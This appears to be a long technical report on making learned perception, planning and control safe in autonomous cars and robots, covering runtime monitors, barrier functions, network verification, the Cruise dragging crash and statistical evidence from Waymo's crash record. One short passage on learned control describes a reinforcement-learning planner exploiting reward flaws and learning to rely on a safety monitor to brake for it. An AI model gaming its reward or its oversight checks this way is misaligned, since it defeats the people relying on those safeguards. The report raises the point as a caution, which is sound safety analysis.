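Distance also has to be measurable in the model's features. The National Academies explain that it may not be, because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. A classifier trained to tell cars, buses and lorries apart can rely on size and shape, so it may have no feature that responds to a load coming loose. A lorry about to shed its load will then have almost the same features as any other lorry, so every test that uses those features will give it an ordinary score, and no threshold can separate the two.

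Training without labels helps only partly, because the network still learns only the kinds of variation in its data. If every lorry in the images has a secure load, the network can't learn how a loose load differs from a secure one. Developers therefore train on data that is as diverse as possible, but the National Academies note that this can't guarantee the data include every relevant kind of variation.

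### Language models as judges of odd scenes

Large language models are trained on a much broader range of material than any driving data set contains, so they may help detect scenes in which every object is familiar but the combination is odd. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) cites real failures in which cars mistook a full moon for a traffic light and a stop sign on a billboard for a real one.

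*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method. A small language model turns a description of the scene into features, and a distance test compares them with the features of stored descriptions of normal operation. If the scene looks odd, a large model decides whether it is dangerous. The distance test runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a drone. In tests on written scene descriptions, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at telling odd scenes from normal ones when the stored descriptions covered enough normal objects.

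The large model had to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in written descriptions of scenes an air taxi might encounter. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it recognised 89 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly called for intervention in 10 percent of the harmless ones. Without this reasoning, it recognised only 65 percent of the dangerous ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than chance.

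Both parts have weaknesses that matter for driving. Sinha and colleagues set the distance test's threshold at the 95th percentile, so it flags 5 percent of normal operation as odd, or about three minutes in every hour. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to give a reasoned answer, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 260 metres in that time. The proposed system therefore keeps several safe manoeuvres available while it waits. In 500 simulated drone flights, the system always reached the chosen refuge, while a planner that ignored the delay did so in 23 percent. However, the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds.

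More recent models still have the delay, at least when they reason at length. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tries to save time by restricting a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to answering "Normal" or "Anomaly". The paper defines an anomaly as a violation of conditions written in the prompt, so engineers are again writing a specification, though in ordinary language.

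*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a car responded correctly, rather than how strange the scene was. If a billboard shows a stop sign, the car should drive past it, and braking hard counts as the anomaly. A vision-language model processes part of a video clip, without the ending, and outputs what the car should do. The system then compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 77 percent of the wrong responses and raised a false alarm on 12 percent of the right ones. When the same model judged the video in a single step, it caught 54 percent, with false alarms on 7 percent.

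A version of the system that used hand-marked decision times did almost as well overall. It caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the lane. Failures to react are usually more dangerous. Half of this version's 42 errors came from a single group of scenes with a painted mural, so its accuracy depends heavily on which scenes the testers included.

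The system took a median of 46.9 seconds to judge a clip, and most clips lasted five seconds, so it can't yet prevent a crash. It could review recorded drives and pick out cases for retraining, where a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. One high-end processor working on six clips at once finished a clip about every ten seconds, so a company that wanted to review everything would need about two such processors for every car in constant use.

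## Learned control and planning, and the limits placed on them

A car that has detected a pedestrian still has to choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. Engineers increasingly use machine learning for these steps too, and a learned component that controls brakes or motors can injure someone even when perception is correct. A simpler mechanism that can override the learned component is a common safeguard. How well it works depends on what it can measure and whether it has a safe action to take.

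### Perceiving, planning and controlling

McDermid and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Learned perception, such as pedestrian detection, is part of understanding. Learned planning decides on an action, such as waiting for a gap in traffic. Learned control turns that decision into physical commands, such as the braking force or the torque at each joint of a robot arm.

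They recommend two separate safety analyses. The first covers errors in the system's representation of its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision. The second covers decisions that would be dangerous even if that representation were perfect. Waymo's cars made the second kind of error when they stopped for a school bus and then drove past it.

In a modular design, separate components pass defined outputs to each other, such as a list of objects or a planned path. After a near miss, engineers can inspect the list to see whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and planned a bad path. In an end-to-end design, a single trained network turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It can use details that an object list would leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder. But the network need not produce an object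 list, so a monitor that requires the distance to the car ahead may need its own perception system.

### How a machine learns to act

In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a task and train a model to choose the same action in the same situation. The model typically fails when its own mistakes lead to situations that the recordings hardly cover, a distribution shift caused by the controller itself. For example, good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. A small steering error therefore puts the car in an unfamiliar position, where another error is more likely.

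In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, usually in simulation, and training favours those that lead to a high reward. It can practise recovering from mistakes, but it may also learn to exploit a flaw in the reward or the simulator.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They trained a driving policy (a rule for choosing actions) on recordings from Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42 percent of scenarios. They then let copies of the policy drive among each other on a map of Singapore, rewarding progress and penalising departures from the original, human-like policy. The success rate rose to over 90 percent.

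That is a large improvement, but each scenario lasted only nine seconds. Even one failure in 1,000 scenarios would mean a failure every two and a half hours of driving. A car also fails if it drives too slowly, so not every failure is a crash. The simulator also supplied the positions of nearby vehicles, so the test left out perception errors.

The deliberately simple reward gave 1 point for reaching the goal and deducted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. If a collision ends the attempt, a manoeuvre with an even chance of success or a crash is worth 0.125 points on average, which is more than the zero earned by waiting forever. The penalty for departing from human-like driving discourages such choices, but the example shows how a reward that produces good average results can penalise crashes far too lightly.

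Vision-language-action models for robots learn largely by imitating demonstrations, and can fail when an object, camera angle or instruction differs from those demonstrations. The models tested in *FailureSpot* failed far too often to control a powerful arm near people without other protection.

### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a primary controller's commands and changes or replaces any that would be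 unsafe. The primary controller in the F-16 was a person, but a neural network could fill the same role.

The oldest widely used form is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified backup. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching rule:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state lies in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

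Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the primary controller's desired command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the machine. The safe set $C_S$ consists of the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't brake in time. A useful monitor therefore has to act while an accident can still be prevented, even if nothing looks wrong yet.

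This arrangement greatly reduces what engineers have to verify, because they need to check the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the inside of the learned controller. They can also retrain the controller without repeating that work. If the monitor's model of the machine is right, the guarantee holds for any primary controller, even one that outputs random commands. However, a sound monitor may not be enough to make every learned controller acceptable.

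### Braking with a barrier function

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then switches completely. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function h of the machine's state x, where h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The machine moves according to

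$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where u is the command, f describes how the machine moves by itself and g how commands affect it. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the edge quickly while h is large, but it has to slow down as h shrinks. At the edge, h must not fall. Under mild technical conditions, Ames and colleagues show that a controller that always obeys this inequality never leaves the safe set. If noise pushes the machine slightly outside, a controller that obeys the inequality steers it back.

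Take a car travelling at speed v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by b = 6 m/s² but take τ = 0.5 seconds to respond. With d as the distance to the obstacle, a suitable function is

$$h = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes respond and 18.75 metres while braking, so h reaches zero at 26.25 metres, and a monitor has to command full braking by that point. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor may have to act at 27.75 metres.

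A barrier function filter starts earlier. Let a be the acceleration, with braking as a negative value, and choose α(h) = h, with time in seconds. Once the brakes respond, h changes at a rate of −v − va/b, and the inequality becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

| Distance, if the car is still at 15 m/s | h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 23.75 m | Acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s² |
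| 41.25 m | 15 m | No acceleration |
| 33.75 m | 7.5 m | Only braking of at least 3 m/s² |
| 26.25 m | 0 m | Only full braking, at 6 m/s² |

The filter passes on the learned controller's command if it meets the limit, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

Choosing h takes care. An engineer might require the car to stay five metres from any obstacle and set h = d − 5. The rate of change of h is then −v, which braking cannot change instantly. When the car is 15 metres from the obstacle and approaching at 15 m/s, h is 10 metres and falls by 15 metres a second, so no command satisfies the inequality. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) warns more generally that the safe set must suit how the machine moves.

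Moving obstacles make the calculation harder. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) applies barrier functions to following another car, where the result also depends on that car's speed and acceleration, and the monitor can measure either one wrongly.

### When the measured distance is wrong

Suppose perception places the obstacle 5 metres too far away. The monitor brakes when the measured distance is 26.25 metres, but the true distance is 21.25 metres. After the half-second delay, 13.75 metres remain, and the speed at impact is

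$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 13.75} \approx 7.7 \text{ m/s}$$

The car hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h, although the monitor followed its rule. If engineers know that the distance error never exceeds 5 metres, they can add that margin and make the monitor brake at 31.25 metres. But a margin doesn't help with a missed detection, because the monitor has no distance to compare with its limit. If the monitor relies on the same object list as the planner, one missed detection leaves both unable to respond to the obstacle.

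The calculation can also fail on a wet road. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 metres to stop, and a monitor that still uses 6 m/s² will let it hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid when the machine deviates significantly from the model on which the guarantee is based. Engineers can account for this uncertainty by always assuming the weakest braking, but the monitor will then intervene more often on dry roads.

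Extra interventions can create risks of their own. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating hard braking by the driverless taxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the problem that unexpected braking may lead to a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely.

### Why the learned controller still matters

Real monitors sometimes fail, so the risk depends partly on how often the learned controller needs the monitor to step in. Suppose a monitor fails to prevent a crash once in 10,000 demands, including failures caused by wrong estimates of distance or road surface. A planner that needs it once an hour will crash about once in 10,000 hours, or once per 300,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. A better planner that needs the same monitor once in 1,000 hours will crash about once per 300 million miles. Hobbs and colleagues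 likewise say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

Even these figures hold only if the monitor is equally reliable with every planner. A poor planner might drive too fast in fog, which also degrades the monitor's sensors. Training can also make a planner depend on the monitor. If a reinforcement learning program trains with a monitor active and receives no penalty for interventions, it may learn to drive straight at obstacles and let the monitor brake.

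A monitor also enforces only the limits that engineers have written into it. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing safety filters for driving mainly check for collisions, the edges of the road and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. The paper proposes also checking longer-term conditions, such as whether a high-level command would take the vehicle into a restricted area. Waymo's cars, for example, could have passed every collision check while driving between the cones into a closed lane.

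The claim about sound monitors is therefore true only if "sound" means that the monitor has correct measurements, a correct model of the machine, a complete list of the relevant dangers and a backup that works from the current state. In an open world, requiring correct measurements and a complete list of dangers brings back the perception and specification problems that the monitor was meant to avoid.

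### What a proof about a network covers

For some small networks, engineers can verify properties of the learned controller itself. The best-known example is a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

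Each network receives five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system's two other inputs, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks it uses.

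A network has 300 internal units called ReLUs. Each outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Fixing which units are on and off reduces the network to linear equations that a computer can solve, but 300 units can form 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property, without trying every combination of on and off units. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. The program lets units temporarily break the on-off rule, repairs them as it goes, and considers a unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. Doing this for about a tenth of the units often determined the rest. If the program shows that no violating input exists, the property holds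 throughout the stated range, including between any points that testers might have tried.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| No "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| "Strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
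| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after "weak left", with large vertical separation | 1 | Violation found |

The violation confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the property. Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.

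The proofs are narrower than their short descriptions suggest. The one about an approaching aircraft covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet a second. They are then less than one second from meeting, and a strong turn, which changes the heading by 3 degrees a second, would hardly matter. The proof rules out an absurd answer in that region, but it doesn't establish that following the advice avoids a collision, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. They also used rounded arithmetic to save computing time, so even the narrower results are not fully guaranteed.

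Verification tools have improved since 2017, but perception models have grown much faster. The National Academies report that at the end of 2024, researchers still compared tools on networks that process small images and are orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models. The tools could not verify even some small networks. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the very large networks behind language and vision-language systems.

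Besides a network's size, its inputs can make formal verification difficult. ACAS Xu takes physical quantities as inputs, so an engineer can write "closer than 1,800 feet" as a condition, but nobody can write "a pedestrian in fog" as a range of pixel values. Formal verification is therefore a realistic option for a small learned controller that receives measured speeds and distances, but other evidence is needed that those measurements are accurate.

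### Speed and force limits for robots beside people

Robot makers can avoid some of the perception problem by limiting what the machine can physically do. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers two ways to protect people who share a space with a moving robot. The robot can slow or stop before anyone reaches it, or it can move gently enough that contact doesn't injure them.

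Keeping a robot arm a safe distance from a worker requires the same kind of calculation as braking a car. Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to respond and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the worker covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres, so the system has to trigger the stop while they are at least 0.89 metres apart. Engineers then add an allowance for sensor error. This protection fails if the system doesn't detect the worker, as a car's monitor does when it misses a pedestrian.

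Limiting the force of contact doesn't depend on detecting anyone. As a rough model, treat the body as a spring of stiffness k and let m be the effective mass of the robot and the body part together. A collision at speed v then produces a peak force of

$$F = v\sqrt{m\,k}$$

With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, an effective mass of 10 kg and an illustrative force limit of 140 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.28 m/s. Reducing the effective mass to 2.5 kg doubles the permitted speed. If a separate safety controller in the drives enforces the speed limit, the arm stays within it whatever a vision-language-action model commands.

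This is the strongest case for using a controller that can't otherwise be verified, but the limits have to suit the whole task. A slow arm holding a knife can still cut someone, because the force acts on a tiny area. If an arm traps a hand against a table and then stops and locks its joints, as many machines do in an emergency, the hand stays trapped.

### When the fallback causes the injury

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and its fallback made things worse after the car had stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. She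 did, but traffic blocked her way, and a human driver in the next lane hit her at 21.7 mph.

The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. According to the investigation, braking immediately would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

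Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay put after others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car began to pull over. The choice between pulling over and staying put thus depended on perception when the woman the car had hit was largely hidden from its lidar. The car stopped again only because a wheel slipped against her body and triggered a separate check on the car's movement. Without that check, which did not rely on recognising people, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

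Koopman points out that the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition", overstates the safety achieved. It means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be minimal. He recommends that a car locate every nearby pedestrian, including any under the vehicle, before it moves again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving, so a short wait could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic encouraged the company to get them off the road quickly.

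Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that a car running the new version would have stayed still. It estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall filing links the fault to a pedestrian low on the ground, but Koopman finds that the woman was at first at least partly on the car's bonnet. If the fault could arise in more situations than Cruise assumed, the estimate may be too optimistic.

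Staying still is the better default after a vehicle hits a person, but it would be a poor response to some other failures, such as one in a fast motorway lane. A fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis that lists the situations in which it could injure someone.

A two-legged robot poses an even harder problem, because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the robot's power, it falls. As a rough estimate, a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg would release about 500 joules as it toppled, and its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s. A child standing beside it could be safer if the robot kept its power and crouched.

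Crouching, however, requires working motors, sensors and balance control. If the balance controller was also trained by reinforcement learning, the backup may be as hard to verify as the controller it replaces, in which case the Simplex architecture loses its main advantage. Barrier functions can still help while the robot is working normally, and Ames and colleagues describe using them to make a robot place its feet safely on stepping stones. If a robot may lose power at any time, keeping people farther away than it can fall is more dependable. This is easy in a fenced factory cell but nearly impossible in a home.

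## How a failure rate can be shown

Monitors, force limits and fallbacks can make accidents less likely, but anyone deciding whether to let a machine operate near people needs to know how often the complete system will hurt someone. The most direct way to find out is to run the system and count its failures. When failures are rare, this takes so much operating time that developers usually need other evidence as well.

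### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure. A trial can be a demand on a shutdown device, an hour of flight or a mile of driving. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

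By the "rule of three", a shutdown device that has worked 300 times in a row could still fail as often as once in 100 demands (3/300), with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000, testers need 3,000 demands without a failure, which they can often produce on a test bench.

Aircraft engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing that they have met this target takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need 34 years.

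Road deaths are more frequent, but still too rare for a fleet to show its death rate quickly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

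Any death during the test raises the requirement:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Proving a small improvement takes much longer. If a fleet causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it needs 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that it is better. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because the fleet would cause about 99 deaths over that distance, but it matters more for a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles for that fleet, which is less than the 275 million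 that the rule of three requires even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

### Why testing alone can't establish one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli asked whether engineers could avoid such long tests. One method is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. This stops producing enough data well before the rate reaches one in a billion, because each failure takes longer to appear as the software improves.

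Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose testers show that each of two separately written programs fails at most once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But to check independence, testers would have to show that joint failures are that rare, which again takes billions of hours. Butler and Finelli concluded that a claim of a failure rate this low depends on an assumption nobody can test in practice.

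Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian statistics, which combines what someone believed before a test with what the test showed. For an observer who at first considers every failure rate equally likely, t hours without a failure imply that

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

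After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, an observer with no other evidence of its reliability can give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To be 99 percent sure that it will survive the next 10,000 hours, the observer needs 990,000 hours without failure. Anyone who wants to claim more from less testing must already have good reason to believe that the system is reliable.

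When engineers already believe a system is very safe, a test without failures can rule out a high failure rate but can hardly distinguish between low ones. Suppose they give a 90 percent chance that the system fails once in a billion hours and a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 10,000. After 30,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If the higher rate were instead one failure in a million hours, its probability would drop only to 9.7 percent, because a system with that rate would pass the same test 97 percent of the time.

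Physics, a simple design and decades of use can support a strong prior belief about a relay or a pressure valve. There is much less support for such a belief about a large neural network, because nobody can read its parameters as a specification and each new model has little history of its own.

### Estimating the risk one situation at a time

Engineers can show a low failure rate much sooner by testing dangerous situations directly instead of waiting for them to happen. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles. If a car passes 3,000 varied simulations of this event, run over a few days, without hitting the child, its failure rate per event is below about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such collision in a billion miles.

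This result covers only the hazard that engineers thought to simulate. It also depends on how well they know how often that hazard occurs and how closely the simulator matches the street. If the simulated children are easier to detect than real ones, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Waymo tested its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human errors. But the sample consists of crashes that people had, so it provides little information about errors that only an automated car would make.

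Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the same idea to data from the field. A component can run in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but controls nothing, so its errors are harmless. Their method divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimates the failure rate separately in each. It then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

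Suppose a detector handles 100,000 encounters without a miss, but only 1,000 of them are in rain at night. Pooling all the encounters gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3 in 100,000. For rain at night alone, the bound is 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. Dividing the data reveals this gap but leaves less evidence for each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight situations and ten produce 1,024, many of which a test fleet will rarely encounter. Herd and colleagues also assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, which is doubtful if a few unusual pedestrians account for most of the misses.

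### Image accuracy is not a failure rate

The National Academies compare a leading vision model's 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (99.9999999 percent accuracy), which they describe as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. Taken at face value, the model's error rate is 30 million times too high.

But the two numbers have different units. The accuracy is per photograph. The National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹, which in aviation usually means per flight hour. At ten images a second, a 3 percent error rate would produce about 1,080 errors an hour, but nearly all of them might be harmless. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as an error on ImageNet, and a tracker can compensate for a missed frame in a video. Pai's sign detector could be wrong in a tenth of its images and still meet its safety target, as long as the misses were independent.

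To convert image errors into accidents per hour, engineers need to know how often a dangerous situation arises, how likely the model is to keep failing throughout it, and how likely the other safeguards are to fail as well. A model with 97 percent accuracy could be adequate or far too dangerous, depending on these figures.

The target also varies between industries. At an average of 30 mph, the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles equals about 330 deaths per billion hours. A car as safe as human drivers would therefore miss a target of one death per billion hours by a factor of more than 300. The National Academies are right that engineers must build safe systems from components that aren't reliable enough alone, but the two percentages don't measure how far short those components fall.

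### Waymo's record on surface streets

Waymo's driverless fleet provides by far the largest body of public evidence on how often a system that depends on machine learning injures people. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences, from which one can work out the totals:

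| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to anyone involved. Three serious crashes is a small number, so the 95 percent reduction is uncertain. But even nine, roughly the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, would be about 85 percent fewer than expected.

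Waymo's figures come from its own analysis, but peer reviewers have examined the method used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The study covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It matched human crashes to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and locations, and sorted them into 11 crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower than the human rate, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99 percent. Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any crash type.

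Waymo's cars improve on human drivers least in rear-end collisions. In the data to June 2026, they had 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected from human drivers. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How to construct a human benchmark

Researchers compare an automated system's crash rate with that of human drivers, which is called the human benchmark. A common mistake is to count crashes for one and crashed vehicles for the other. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Researchers usually count crashed vehicles for an automated fleet, so they have to do the same for human drivers. Across the US in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the benchmark would make an automated fleet look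 about 75 percent worse than using 3.3.

Location also matters, because busy streets have more crashes per mile. Waymo starts with police records and mileage for each area, then gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo's results for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use the correction.

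Fewer people are also injured because driverless cars travel empty on their way to customers. This can't explain most of the difference, because the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is equally large, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

The average rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and old cars without modern safety features. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

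### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents on private property and cases where the automation was off, which left 736 crashes across several companies.

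Many of these were tiny scrapes that a human driver would never report. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 collisions per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

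The comparison depends heavily on this judgement. If the researchers had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents, its rate would have been 83 percent higher than the human one. If they had counted only the 25 they were sure about, it would have been 88 percent lower. The difference would disappear if they were wrong about roughly 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected, which is unlikely. Their classification also agrees fairly well with separate information on police involvement, which the reports mention for 68 percent of the "yes" cases and 16 percent of the "no" cases.

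Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test, and the model classified 26.8 percent of the crashes as "yes" or "maybe". If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61 percent below the human rate. Jang also found that some descriptions omit an injury or an airbag deployment recorded elsewhere in the same report, so reading the descriptions alone misses some serious crashes.

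Teoh and colleagues analyzed the data independently, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports. Their study also matches the roads driven by Waymo's cars and by humans less closely than Waymo's own analysis does. Almost half of the Waymo crashes it counted were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

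### Why San Francisco looks different

Teoh and colleagues' results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. In Waymo's own data, the largest reduction in injury crashes was in San Francisco, at 90 percent.

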